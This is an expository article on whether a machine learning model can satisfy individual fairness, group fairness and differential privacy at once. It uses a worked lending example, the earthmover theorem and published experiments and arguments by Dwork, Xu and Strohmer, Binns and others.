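# Individual fairness and group fairness under privacy constraints: whether one model can satisfy both

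## What individual fairness, group fairness and differential privacy each require

Machine learning models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. They learn patterns from records of past cases and apply them to new people, so they can repeat earlier discrimination. Research on algorithmic fairness tries to define fair treatment by a model and to build models that meet the definition.

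The two main families of fairness definition are individual fairness and group fairness. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar decisions. Group fairness requires that outcomes or error rates be equal, or nearly equal, across groups defined by a protected attribute such as race or sex. Researchers disagree about whether one model can satisfy both. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) review methods for satisfying both in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* and call the two ideals "often mathematically incompatible".

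The records used to train a model may contain salaries, debts or illnesses, and outsiders can sometimes recover these details from the finished model. Differential privacy limits that risk by guaranteeing that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output.

Individual fairness compares pairs of people and must hold for every pair. Group fairness compares averages over groups, so it can hold while particular people fare badly. Differential privacy compares pairs of datasets, only one of which the model's builder has. The two fairness requirements constrain the decisions a model makes, while differential privacy constrains the procedure that turns records into a model.

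### A lending example

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Every applicant has a score of 0.8 or 0.4, which is their chance of repaying. Half of group A scores 0.8, but only a fifth of group B does.

| | Score 0.8 | Score 0.4 | Total | Expected repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 400 | 800 | 480 |
| Group B | 40 | 160 | 200 | 96 |
| Both groups | 440 | 560 | 1,000 | 576 |

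The last column follows from the scores. In group A, we expect 400 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.4 = 480 people to repay, or 60% of the group. In group B, we expect 40 × 0.8 + 160 × 0.4 = 96 people to repay, or 48%.

The lender may make decisions partly at random. It could approve everyone who scores 0.8, for instance, and toss a weighted coin for everyone else. A rule is therefore a pair of approval probabilities: p for applicants who score 0.8 and q for applicants who score 0.4. (A lender that treats the groups differently needs one such pair for each group.)

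Accuracy is the expected share of correct decisions, where a correct decision means approving someone who would repay or refusing someone who would not. Approving an applicant with a score of 0.8 is correct 80% of the time and refusing that applicant is correct 20% of the time; at a score of 0.4 the figures are 40% and 60%. Adding these up over all 1,000 applicants gives

accuracy = 0.424 + 0.264p − 0.112q.

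The most accurate rule sets p = 1 and q = 0. It approves the high scorers, refuses the low scorers and gets 68.8% of decisions right.

### Individual fairness

The formal version of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It starts from a similarity metric d, a function giving the distance between two people for the purpose of one task. A rule M then assigns each person a probability for each outcome. The Lipschitz condition is that, for every pair of people x and y,

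D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In words, two people's chances of each outcome may differ by no more than the distance between them. The usual choice for D is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two people's probabilities. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, it is simply the difference between their chances of approval.

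In the lending example, distance is the difference in scores. Two applicants with the same score are at distance 0 whatever their groups, so they must have the same chance of a loan, and the lender cannot use separate rules for A and B. Applicants with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 are 0.4 apart, so p and q may differ by at most 0.4. The most accurate rule breaks this limit because its p and q differ by 1.

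Dwork and colleagues choose the decision rule that minimises the decision-maker's expected loss, subject to the Lipschitz condition. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. The lender's problem is small enough to solve by hand. The solution is p = 1 and q = 0.6, which lowers accuracy from 68.8% to 62.1%.

This solution requires random decisions. If a lender gives a firm yes or no at each score, two people's chances of approval can differ only by 0 or 1, and a difference of 1 exceeds the permitted 0.4. The lender can then be individually fair only by approving everyone or refusing everyone. With random decisions, the guarantee applies to people's chances rather than their results, so two applicants who both score 0.4 can still receive different answers.

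Individual fairness depends on the metric, and a suitable one is hard to find. Dwork and colleagues expect an outside body, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, to impose or propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They concede that justifying the assumption that a suitable metric is available is among the most difficult parts of their scheme. Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks*, call this difficulty the obvious drawback of individual fairness. The lending example avoids the problem by assuming that the score equals the chance of repaying, but real credit scores aren't guaranteed to do so. If a score understates how reliably people in group B repay, a metric based on that score contains the same error, and a lender can satisfy the Lipschitz condition while treating group B badly.

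Many papers instead use threshold individual fairness, which requires that people within a set distance receive scores within a set tolerance. This is weaker than the Lipschitz condition, although Benítez-Peña and colleagues present the two as equivalent. A rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition also satisfies a threshold version, because a limit on the distance between two people limits the difference in their treatment. The reverse is not true. If the lender sets the distance at 0.3, the requirement does not apply to a pair of applicants with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and the lender may go back to approving every high scorer and refusing every low scorer.

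### Group fairness

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

Pr[approved | group A] = Pr[approved | group B].

The parity gap is the difference between the two rates. Under the lender's most accurate rule, 50% of group A and 20% of group B get loans, so the gap is 30 percentage points. Lawyers often divide the disadvantaged group's rate by the other group's instead, which gives 40% here. The "80% rule", a rule of thumb in the US legal literature, flags ratios below 80%.

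Statistical parity is easy to check because it doesn't depend on who would repay, but that is also its main weakness. Suppose the lender approves all 400 high scorers in group A, but in group B refuses all 40 high scorers and approves 100 of the 160 low scorers. Each group then has an approval rate of 50%. Dwork and colleagues warn that a hostile decision-maker could do this on purpose, choosing unqualified members of a group to build a case against the group later. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that the same pattern can arise unintentionally when a lender has too little data on one group to tell its good risks from its bad ones.

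Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed two alternatives that take account of the true outcome. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates across groups. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to:

Pr[approved | group A, would repay] = Pr[approved | group B, would repay].

Equalized odds adds a matching condition for people who would default, so that false positive rates are equal as well.

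The lender's most accurate rule fails both tests. Of the 480 expected repayers in group A, 320 score 0.8 and get loans, a true positive rate of 67%. In group B, 32 of the 96 expected repayers get loans, or 33%. The false positive rates are 25% in group A (80 of 320 expected defaulters) and about 8% in group B (8 of 104). A reliable borrower in group B is half as likely to get a loan as one in group A, although the lender never looks at group membership. The perverse rule that achieved statistical parity also fails equal opportunity, because it gives loans to only 40 of group B's 96 expected repayers, or 42%, against 67% in group A.

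One argument for the outcome-based measures is that a perfect model always satisfies them. A lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 60% of group A and 48% of group B. This lender would satisfy equalized odds, because every repayer and no defaulter would get a loan, but would have a parity gap of 12 points. Hardt and colleagues regard this as a flaw in statistical parity, since a prediction that matches what happens can hardly count as discrimination. People who think the difference in repayment rates results from past injustice may not be persuaded.

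Studies of privately trained models often measure another criterion, accuracy parity, which Fioretto and colleagues define as equal misclassification rates across groups. The lender's most accurate rule gets 70% of decisions right in group A and 64% in group B.

All of these measures are averages, and none uses a similarity metric. But a theorem links statistical parity to individual fairness. It shows that the parity gap of an individually fair rule is at most the earthmover distance between the two groups, which is the least average distance that people in one group must be moved to match the distribution of the other.

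### Differential privacy

Exact statistics can reveal private information about individuals. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, imagine a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires one more person and updates the average to $505,000. Neither average reveals the new employee's salary on its own, but anyone who has both can multiply 505,000 by 26, subtract 25 times 500,000, and learn that it is $630,000. If the company had added some random noise to each average, nobody could tell how much of the change came from the new salary.

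Differential privacy makes this idea precise. The definition dates from 2006, and Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give it in updated form. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. Let T be a randomised procedure, such as one that trains a lending model on a file of past loans. T is differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets X and X′ and every set S of possible outputs,

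Pr[T(X) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[T(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy parameter ε limits how much one record can shift output probabilities, and a smaller ε means more privacy. When δ = 0, changing one record can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely if ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely if ε = 1.

Approximate differential privacy allows a small failure term δ, while pure differential privacy sets δ = 0 and allows no exception to the bound. Researchers want δ to be far below one divided by the number of records. Dwork and colleagues show why in the privacy paper with a bad procedure that publishes each record in full with some small probability. No finite ε makes this procedure purely private, because a published record could never have appeared if its owner had been absent. But it meets the approximate definition with δ equal to the probability of publication. With 1,000 records and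 δ = 1/1,000, it exposes one person's full record per run, on average.

"Differ in one person's record" can mean either that one of two neighbouring datasets has an extra record, or that they are the same size and one record has different contents. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so moving from the first definition to the second at most doubles ε. A bigger difference arises when one person has several records. In the taxi example in OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a person may take up to ten trips, and protecting single trips needs only a tenth of the noise that protecting the whole person does, at the same ε. Similarly, a lender that protects single loans gives a weaker guarantee than one that protects borrowers. The protection should also cover the whole record. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) requires a private learner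 to conceal a person's features as well as the outcome it is trying to predict, which for the lender means group, score and repayment.

Differential privacy hides individuals but not facts about populations. A private medical study can still establish that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer can then raise a smoker's premiums, whether or not that smoker took part. This matters for fairness because a lender using a sound private procedure can likewise learn that group B repays less often than group A and act on it.

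In central differential privacy, a trusted party holds the raw data and adds noise to results, whereas local differential privacy randomises each record before anyone collects it. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the central version needs the least noise, but people often want privacy because they distrust the data collector. *Differentially Private k-Means with Constant Multiplicative Error* (2018) states that a local algorithm may access a person's record only through randomised reports, and that all the reports about that person must together satisfy the privacy bound.

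The simplest local mechanism is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed for surveys in 1965. Each person reports the true value with a set probability and otherwise reports a false one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have missed a debt payment and that each person tells the truth with a probability of two thirds. On average, about 133 of the 200 will say they missed a payment, and so will about 267 of the other 800, for a total of 400. An analyst who knows the probabilities can use that total to estimate that 200 people missed a payment, but most of the admissions are false and anyone can deny theirs. Because each person is twice as likely to report the true value as a false one, ε is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

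Randomised response is less accurate than having a trusted party add the noise. At ε = 1, a trusted party can release a count of this kind with noise that has a standard deviation of about 1.4, however large the dataset. By the formulas in the privacy paper by Dwork and colleagues, randomised response with 1,000 people has a standard deviation of about 30. Error on that scale is tolerable in a count over group A's 800 members. It is more serious in a count over group B's 200 members, where the standard deviation would be about 14, because that is a larger share of the group.

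Post-processing, which means changing an output after the procedure has computed it, cannot weaken differential privacy if it does not use the data again. This is because any event in the altered output corresponds to some event in the original output, which already obeys the privacy bound. A lender with a differentially private model can therefore round its scores or raise its approval threshold without any loss of privacy.

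Adjusting a private model to make it fairer to groups may not preserve its privacy guarantee. Hardt and colleagues adjust a finished model to satisfy equal opportunity, but choosing the adjustment requires knowing how scores, groups and outcomes are related. If the lender estimates this from the original records, it must add noise again. The privacy losses add up, so a model trained at ε = 0.5 and an adjustment computed at ε = 0.5 give a combined guarantee of ε = 1. Adjustments can also affect individual fairness. The Lipschitz condition still holds if the same function is applied to everyone's outcomes, but it can fail if each group gets a different function.

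The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census release. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's guidance on assessing claims of differential privacy.

### Why the question is about useful models

It is easy to satisfy every one of these requirements at once. A constant classifier, a model that gives everyone the same decision, will do it. If the lender approves all 1,000 applicants, any two people have identical chances, so the Lipschitz condition holds for any metric at all. Approval rates are 100% in both groups, as are the true positive rates and the false positive rates, which takes care of statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. And if the lender settles on this policy without consulting any records, no record can affect it, so it is differentially private even at ε = 0. (A lender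 that consults its files to decide between approving everyone and refusing everyone has to make that choice privately too.)

A constant classifier always meets all the requirements, but it ignores the scores. In the lending example, approving everyone is correct 57.6% of the time, and it means lending to all 424 people who are likely to default. Refusing everyone is correct 42.4% of the time. The useful question is therefore whether a model can meet all the requirements and still beat 57.6%, the accuracy of the best constant classifier.

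Privacy makes that harder in a way that may not be obvious from the lending table. A lender could adopt the rule "approve everyone who scores 0.8" without looking at any records, and the choice would reveal nothing about anyone. But the rule's accuracy and its fairness to group B depend on who the applicants are and how they repay. The lender can learn this only from records, and differential privacy limits how much the resulting model can depend on any one of them. The constant classifier avoids this problem because it is fair to every possible population.

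## The case that the two kinds of fairness conflict

A lender that sets privacy aside, and asks only for exact individual fairness and exact statistical parity, still cannot beat the best constant classifier in the lending example. Individual fairness requires one pair of approval probabilities, p for high scorers and q for low scorers, for both groups. Group A's approval rate is then 0.5p + 0.5q and group B's is 0.2p + 0.8q, which gives

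parity gap = 0.3 × (p − q).

The gap is zero only when p equals q, and then everyone has the same chance of a loan. The best such rule approves everyone.

| Rule | p | q | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 1 | 0 | 68.8% | 30 points |
| Most accurate that meets the Lipschitz condition | 1 | 0.6 | 62.1% | 12 points |
| Most accurate that also has exact parity | 1 | 1 | 57.6% | 0 |

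Individual fairness helps group B here because it requires the lender to approve 60% of low scorers, and most of group B are low scorers. The approval gap falls from 30 points to 12. Individual fairness doesn't narrow it any further, and closing each remaining point lowers accuracy by about 0.37 points, until approval no longer depends on the scores.

Choosing equal opportunity instead of parity doesn't remove the conflict. Under a single pair of probabilities, the two groups' true positive rates differ by (p − q)/3, which is also zero only when p equals q.

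The conflict in the example is stark partly because there are only two scores. With three or more, a lender could offset one difference between the groups against another and reach exact parity without treating everyone alike. But if group A has the larger share of applicants above every possible cut-off, any such rule must give some higher scorers a worse chance of a loan than some lower scorers, which few lenders would want.

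### The earthmover theorem

Dwork and colleagues proved that when no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest parity gap a Lipschitz rule can produce equals the earthmover distance between the groups. In the lending example that distance is 0.12, so the 12-point gap in the table is the largest such a rule can produce.

One half of the theorem, that the gap can never exceed the earthmover distance, has a short proof. Pair the members of group A with members of group B so that everyone within a group appears equally often. (Mathematicians call such a pairing a coupling.) Group A is four times as large, so each person in group B gets four partners. Within each pair, the Lipschitz condition limits the difference in approval chances to the distance between the two people. Now average over all the pairs. The average difference in approval chances is simply the parity gap, because the pairing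 counts everyone in a group equally. So

parity gap ≤ average distance within pairs.

This holds for every possible pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance, and that smallest average is the earthmover distance by definition.

In the lender example, the best pairing matches people with the same score as far as possible. Each person in group B is paired with four people in group A, so group B's 40 high scorers are paired with 160 of group A's high scorers. Group B's 160 low scorers need 640 partners, so they are paired with all 400 of group A's low scorers and its remaining 240 high scorers. Only those last 240 pairs contain people with different scores, and the two people in each are 0.4 apart. The average distance over all 800 pairs is 240 × 0.4 / 800 = 0.12.

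The other half of the theorem is that some Lipschitz rule reaches this limit. Dwork and colleagues prove this with linear programming. Finding the Lipschitz rule with the largest gap between the groups' approval rates and finding the pairing with the smallest average distance are dual forms of the same optimisation problem, and they have the same answer. The assumption about distances matters because two people's chances of approval can never differ by more than 1, however far apart a metric places them. In the lending example, approving all high scorers and 60% of low scorers reaches the limit.

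The same argument applies to other pairs of groups. Among expected repayers, two thirds of group A and one third of group B score 0.8, so the earthmover distance between them is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.133. Under the lender's best Lipschitz rule, the true positive rates are 86.7% and 73.3%, a gap equal to that distance.

If two groups have the same distribution of relevant qualities, the earthmover distance is zero and every Lipschitz rule gives parity. If the groups differ, parity is not guaranteed. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, take the theorem to mean that the two kinds of fairness cannot hold together when the groups' features are very different. That goes too far, since the theorem limits the largest possible gap but does not require any rule to have one. Benítez-Peña and colleagues err in the other direction when they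 suggest that Lipschitz constraints can reduce group disparities if the groups occupy well-separated regions, because the theorem's limit is weakest in that case.

The theorem establishes that individual fairness permits a large gap between dissimilar groups. A decision-maker who cares about accuracy will often have a reason to create such a gap, as the lender does.

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the problem using an advertising network that shows people loan offers. A minority makes up 10% of the population. The metric, which roughly follows credit scores, divides everyone into two clusters so far apart that the Lipschitz condition puts no real limit on how differently the network treats them. The low-credit cluster contains 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority, which are equal numbers of people. The network shows better terms to the high-credit cluster.

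Suppose a regulator now demands parity, and assume for simplicity that the whole minority is in the low-credit cluster. Minority members must then see the better offer as often as majority members do, and most of the majority are in the other cluster. The network must also treat majority members in the low-credit cluster the same way as the minority members there, because they are similar. Both requirements can be met only if everyone has the same odds of seeing each offer.

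Without parity, a hostile lender has an easy way to discriminate. It can replace the low-credit offer with a message designed to drive customers away. That would cost it 90% of its minority customers and only 10% of its majority customers, and it would never break the Lipschitz condition. Individual fairness alone therefore leaves the minority exposed, while individual fairness plus parity leaves the lender with nothing to base a decision on. (Dwork and colleagues respond by relaxing the Lipschitz condition between groups, in a construction they call fair affirmative action.)

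### Parity without fairness to individuals

Parity has the opposite weakness, because a rule can satisfy it and still treat individuals badly. Dwork and colleagues give three examples.

In one example, an organisation recruiting talented people doesn't know that talented students choose different fields in different communities. The minority steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. If the organisation recruits from economics, it can hire equal proportions of both groups and still pick the minority's less talented members. It makes this mistake without intending harm, because it ignores group membership.

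In another example, a hostile decision-maker deliberately picks unqualified members of a group. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and report a milder version in hiring. Some firms know that auditors will count the minority candidates they interview, so they interview enough of them but take less care to invite the best.

In the remaining example, an advertiser shows an advertisement for a product to members of the minority who are likely to want it and to members of the majority who almost certainly don't. Both groups see the advertisement equally often, but nearly everyone who clicks on it belongs to the minority, so the advertiser can use clicks to pick out minority customers.

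These examples show that parity is insufficient, but not that it must conflict with individual fairness. A lender that chose carefully within each group would avoid the self-fulfilling prophecy. A stronger argument for conflict must show that even a well-meaning decision-maker who reaches parity as accurately as possible will treat similar people differently.

### Why the most accurate form of parity breaks the Lipschitz condition

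Xu and Strohmer (2024) argue in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that the two kinds of fairness conflict. They start with a model's predictions, such as students' future grade averages, and adjust them so that their distribution is the same in every group, with the smallest possible average squared change. The adjustment may use group membership. They treat the original prediction as the measure of a person's qualification, so two people are similar if their original predictions are close.

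When predictions vary continuously, this problem has a single solution. It moves each group's distribution to a common one that lies between them, called the Wasserstein barycenter. If the prediction is a single number, the method matches people by rank. With equal numbers of men and women, a man and a woman at the same percentile of their own groups both receive the average of their two predictions.

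Suppose that women's predicted grades are 0.4 higher than men's at every percentile. A man with a prediction of 3.0 has the same rank as a woman with 3.4, so both receive 3.2. But a woman with a prediction of 3.0 has the same rank as a man with 2.6, so both receive 2.8. The man and the woman who both started at 3.0 now differ by 0.4. The Lipschitz condition requires people at distance 0 to receive the same result. Allowing results to differ by 10 or 1,000 times the distance would not change this, because any multiple of zero is zero.

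Zhou (2022), in *Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness*, gives a version with yes-or-no decisions. Fifty men and fifty women apply for a university course, and the university admits the ten highest scorers from each group. The tenth-best man scores 90 and the tenth-best woman scores 85, so a woman with 85 gets a place while a man with the same score does not.

Xu and Strohmer prove that this always happens if the original predictions don't already satisfy parity and the adjustment can handle any prediction for a member of any group. Both assumptions are mild, because there is nothing to adjust if parity already holds, and a usable system has to be able to process anyone who applies.

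Adjusting predictions only part of the way to parity still violates the Lipschitz condition. Xu and Strohmer consider the whole accuracy–parity frontier, the set of adjustments that reach each level of disparity with the smallest loss of accuracy. These adjustments move each prediction part of the way towards its fully adjusted value. In the grades example, going 10% of the way would leave a gap of 0.04 between the man's and the woman's predictions, where the condition allows none. Every point on the frontier violates the condition except the one where no prediction changes.

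Xu and Strohmer show that adding random noise to the adjusted predictions doesn't solve the problem here, although randomness helped the lender in the earlier example. If the noise averages zero, the man and the woman still have different expected results, and if it has the same distribution for both, their results still have different distributions.

The proof is sound, but "incompatible" here means only that requiring individual fairness would rule out the most accurate solution. A rule that satisfies both requirements may still be useful, and the theorem does not quantify how much accuracy it would lose. The result also depends on treating the original predictions as the true measure of similarity, although they may underrate one group.

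### When a looser standard leaves room

Threshold individual fairness gives a different answer, because it lets people with identical qualifications receive slightly different scores. Suppose that people within distance r of each other must receive scores within a tolerance t, and let L be the largest change that the parity adjustment makes to anyone's prediction. Xu and Strohmer show that the most accurate form of parity meets this requirement whenever

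L ≤ (t − r) / 2.

Two people start at most r apart, and the adjustment moves each of them by at most L. Even if it moves them in opposite directions, they end up at most r + 2L apart, which the condition ensures is no more than t. For example, if people within 0.05 of each other must receive scores within 0.25 of each other, the adjustment may change predictions by up to 0.1.

Nobody can improve on this condition without further information about the groups. If two groups' predictions follow bell curves of the same width, with averages t apart, full parity shifts everyone by t/2, one group up and the other down. Two people from different groups with the same original prediction then end up t apart, the largest gap the tolerance allows.

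If L is too large for full parity, part of the frontier is still attainable. The largest change is proportional to the fraction of the way moved toward parity, so the lender or university can go at least (t − r) / 2L of the way and stay within the tolerance. When t equals r, that fraction is zero and the guarantee covers only the original predictions, as under the Lipschitz condition.

Xu and Strohmer applied this formula to two datasets, using both linear regression and small neural networks. On data from 20,454 law students, the models predicted grade averages while removing differences between white and non-white students. On data from 1,994 US communities, they predicted crime rates while removing differences between communities above and below 30% African American. For linear regression, L was 0.959 on the student data and 1.045 on the crime data. The networks had higher values, about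 1.26 and 1.385, so they needed a looser tolerance to reach the same fraction of parity. When the models predicted eleven features of a community at once, L rose to 3.396 for regression and 5.765 for the network.

The resulting plots mark the first 30%, 60% and 90% of the frontier as compatible with individual fairness. Xu and Strohmer chose the tolerances to produce these percentages, setting t − r to 30%, 60% and 90% of 2L, so the percentages are not findings about the data. The values of L are more informative. To guarantee full parity for the law students under linear regression, the tolerance has to exceed r by about 1.92. On a four-point grade scale, that would let two students with identical original predictions end up almost two points apart, which is hardly similar treatment.

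The conflict may be milder than that, because Xu and Strohmer calculated L from an upper bound that uses the most extreme prediction in the sample. The largest change for any actual student could be smaller. The guarantee is also set by the worst pair of people, and most pairs will fare better.

A further result covers the complete system, in which a trained model makes predictions from people's features and those predictions are then adjusted. If the model alone keeps its predictions for similar people within some tolerance of each other, the adjusted system keeps them within that tolerance plus 2L. The linear model's predictions for two law students differ by at most 0.1265 times the distance between their features. Adjusting the predictions 30% of the way to parity adds about 0.58 to that limit, whatever the distance. For students with similar features, nearly all of the permitted difference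 in treatment therefore comes from the parity adjustment.

### Measured trade-offs

Measuring how severe the conflict is in ordinary use takes experiments, because the theorems concern optimal rules and worst-case pairs. Many researchers have run such experiments on Adult, a standard dataset of demographic records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

In one experiment, *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) trained models on 36,177 people from the Adult dataset and tested them on another 9,045. The models did not receive sex as an input and were penalised for scores that varied with it. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty reduced the parity gap between men and women by 41%. It also reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for logistic regression and 0.9 points for a smoothed support vector machine, another standard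 classifier.

This trade-off is much better than the lender's. It also avoids the kind of violation that Xu and Strohmer describe, because a model that doesn't use sex as an input must give the same score to a man and a woman whose other recorded details match. But 59% of the original gap remained under the strongest penalty. The experiment also did not measure individual fairness, so we don't know whether the penalty pushed apart the scores of people who were similar but not identical.

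Zhou measured both kinds of fairness on several real datasets. Simply deleting the protected attribute generally gave the best individual fairness. Once that was done, further progress towards group fairness generally came at the expense of individual fairness. Using simulated data, Zhou then varied how far apart the groups were. The loss of individual fairness was greater when the groups' distributions were further apart, as the earthmover theorem would lead one to expect. It also tended to be greater when the distance came from a difference in averages and not from a difference in spread. A likely explanation is that closing a gap in averages means shifting everyone in a group, while a difference in spread mostly affects people at the extremes. (Wu and colleagues describe the result about distance as a finding on Adult, but Zhou's abstract attributes it to the simulations.)

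Some measurements look more encouraging. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, link each person to others in a network and smooth the data across the links before making a prediction. They measure individual unfairness by comparing each person's prediction with the average for their five nearest neighbours. On German, a dataset of 1,000 people labelled by credit risk, they found that giving up 2% of accuracy could improve both this measure and the parity gap by 33%.

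Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also averaged results over German, Adult and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal offenders. Compared with ordinary logistic regression, linking people to their nearest neighbours reduced the parity gap by 13.2 points and the difference between neighbours by 4.5 points, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. They think parity improved because people's nearest neighbours often came from both groups, so smoothing mixed the groups.

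So the two kinds of fairness can improve together, at least when a model starts with plenty of room for improvement in both. The evidence for this is limited, though. Smoothing makes predictions more alike, and a constant classifier would get a perfect score on both measures, so some of the joint improvement may only reflect more uniform predictions. The neighbour measure is an average, which can hide bad treatment of particular people, and a stricter measure based on the Lipschitz condition barely changed. Networks that combined nearest-neighbour links with links designed to produce parity ought to have served both aims, but they did worse on parity than networks with nearest-neighbour links alone.

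### Methods that pursue both

Benítez-Peña and colleagues searched the literature for methods that deal with both kinds of fairness. Many papers mentioned both in their introductions but addressed only one. After excluding these, they list 16 works, one of which is philosophical.

The most common approach is to add two penalties to the quantity that a model minimises during training:

total loss = prediction error + a × (group unfairness) + b × (individual unfairness).

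The weights a and b determine the penalty for each kind of unfairness. A developer can try different weights to see the available compromises and choose one. The trade-off remains, however, and the reviewers found little guidance on how to choose the weights or relate them to legal requirements. Other methods change the training data, or adjust decisions afterwards in borderline cases, where a small change can reduce a group disparity.

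The evidence for these methods is fairly limited. Nine of the 16 works used the Adult dataset, and most of the others used similar tables of personal records, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to images or text. Only 56% of the works had public code. Several of the methods require a lot of computation, but only one study systematically examined how the amount of computation trades off against fairness and accuracy. Most of the methods also assume that the developer knows every person's protected attribute during training, which real organisations often don't.

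Benítez-Peña and colleagues conclude that individual and group fairness are mathematically incompatible "except in trivial cases" and that developers have to manage the tension between them. They base the first claim partly on a theorem by Xu and Strohmer, but that theorem excludes only the most accurate form of parity, and only under the Lipschitz condition. The practical advice has better support. In the experiments that measured both kinds of fairness, a model could often gain some of each with a modest loss of accuracy, but none produced a useful model with both exact parity and exact individual fairness.

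## The case that the conflict is only apparent

All the results so far take the similarity metric as given. The lender measures distance by credit score, and Xu and Strohmer measure it by a model's original predictions. But Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict comes from assumptions people make when they choose the metric. On this view, individual and group fairness can express the same moral commitments, and they clash only when a decision-maker combines versions of them that rest on opposite beliefs about why groups differ.

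Binns starts with an employer that uses a model to pick candidates for interview. The model favours men, so the employer adjusts it. One man is then turned down and points to women with very similar qualifications who got interviews. Many papers treat this as a choice between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. Binns instead asks whether the man and the women really were similar, which depends on what it took each of them to get those qualifications.

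### The same commitments behind both ideals

Individual fairness resembles Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike, which philosophers call consistency. The principle doesn't specify which similarities matter. A man and a woman with the same qualifications are alike only if we ignore their sex, and consistency alone gives no reason to ignore it.

Binns draws on luck egalitarianism, the view that inequality is unjust when it results from bad luck rather than people's own choices. This view can support group fairness, since nobody chooses their race or sex, but it can also guide a similarity metric. Suppose two applicants have the same exam score, but one took the exam in a second language. An egalitarian could count that applicant as better qualified. The metric would then correct for a disadvantage while still comparing individuals.

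Binns thinks of individual fairness as a kind of group fairness with very small groups, because an individually fair model still generalises. It gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features, however different their circumstances. Binns therefore disagrees with the idea that only individual fairness treats people as individuals. Anyone who objects to all generalisation should want case-by-case judgment instead of a model.

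Binns concludes that the choice of measure should follow from a view about what causes the gap between groups, and that each view has a matching measure of either kind:

| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Metric based on raw features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

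Equal calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups. The lender's scores meet this standard because 40% of low scorers in each group repay.

The usual conflict is between a raw metric and statistical parity. An adjusted metric conflicts with equal calibration in the same way. Two group measures can also conflict with each other. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, showed that a model can't in general have both equal calibration and equal false positive rates. So for Binns, the important disagreement is about what causes the gap.

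In one of Binns's examples, a bank finds that women have repaid loans less often than men. It learns that clerks were more lenient with men's deadlines and that women were more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank considers these causes unjust, it has the same justification for reweighting its historical data to bring the groups closer together as it has for correcting the women's records before it measures similarity.

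In *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, Mendez and Kampik (2026) also call the two ideals complementary. They suggest that group fairness deals with attributes that should be irrelevant to a decision and individual fairness with attributes that are relevant. Their example has six loan applicants in two groups of three. Two people in each group have the essential qualification, so a lender can satisfy both ideals by lending to those four. But this works only because the qualification is equally common in both groups, in which case the ideals don't conflict anyway.

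### How beliefs about the data determine the metric

Binns's argument is close to one in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016), which separates the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the features it can measure. A college may want students with grit, for instance, but can observe only their answers to a questionnaire. Ideally, a similarity metric would compare people's true qualities. Since nobody can observe these directly, any metric depends on an assumption about how those qualities relate to the data.

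Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the distances between people in the data nearly match the true distances. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities, even if they differ in the data.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses reoffending to illustrate the contrast. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, arrest records will exaggerate that group's rate of reoffending. Someone who assumes "what you see is what you get" treats the records as accurate, while someone who assumes "we're all equal" takes the true rate to be the same in both groups, even if the recorded rates differ.

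People can hold "we're all equal" as a factual belief or as a moral one. On the moral reading, the groups may really differ, but for reasons that are outside people's control and that the decision should ignore. Friedler and colleagues treat both readings as one assumption because the mathematics is the same.

Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different guarantee. Under "what you see is what you get," a rule that treats people similarly according to the data also treats them similarly according to their true qualities. The proof adds up the errors, so if the measured distances are wrong by at most 0.01 and the rule distorts them by at most 0.02, the difference in two people's treatment is within 0.03 of the true distance between them. Under "we're all equal," a rule that gives groups similar outcomes avoids discrimination, which they define as distorting the distances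 between groups more than the distances within them.

Each method can do harm if the other's assumption is true. Enforcing parity is unfair to individuals if the data are accurate, and treating people similarly based on biased data carries the bias into the decisions.

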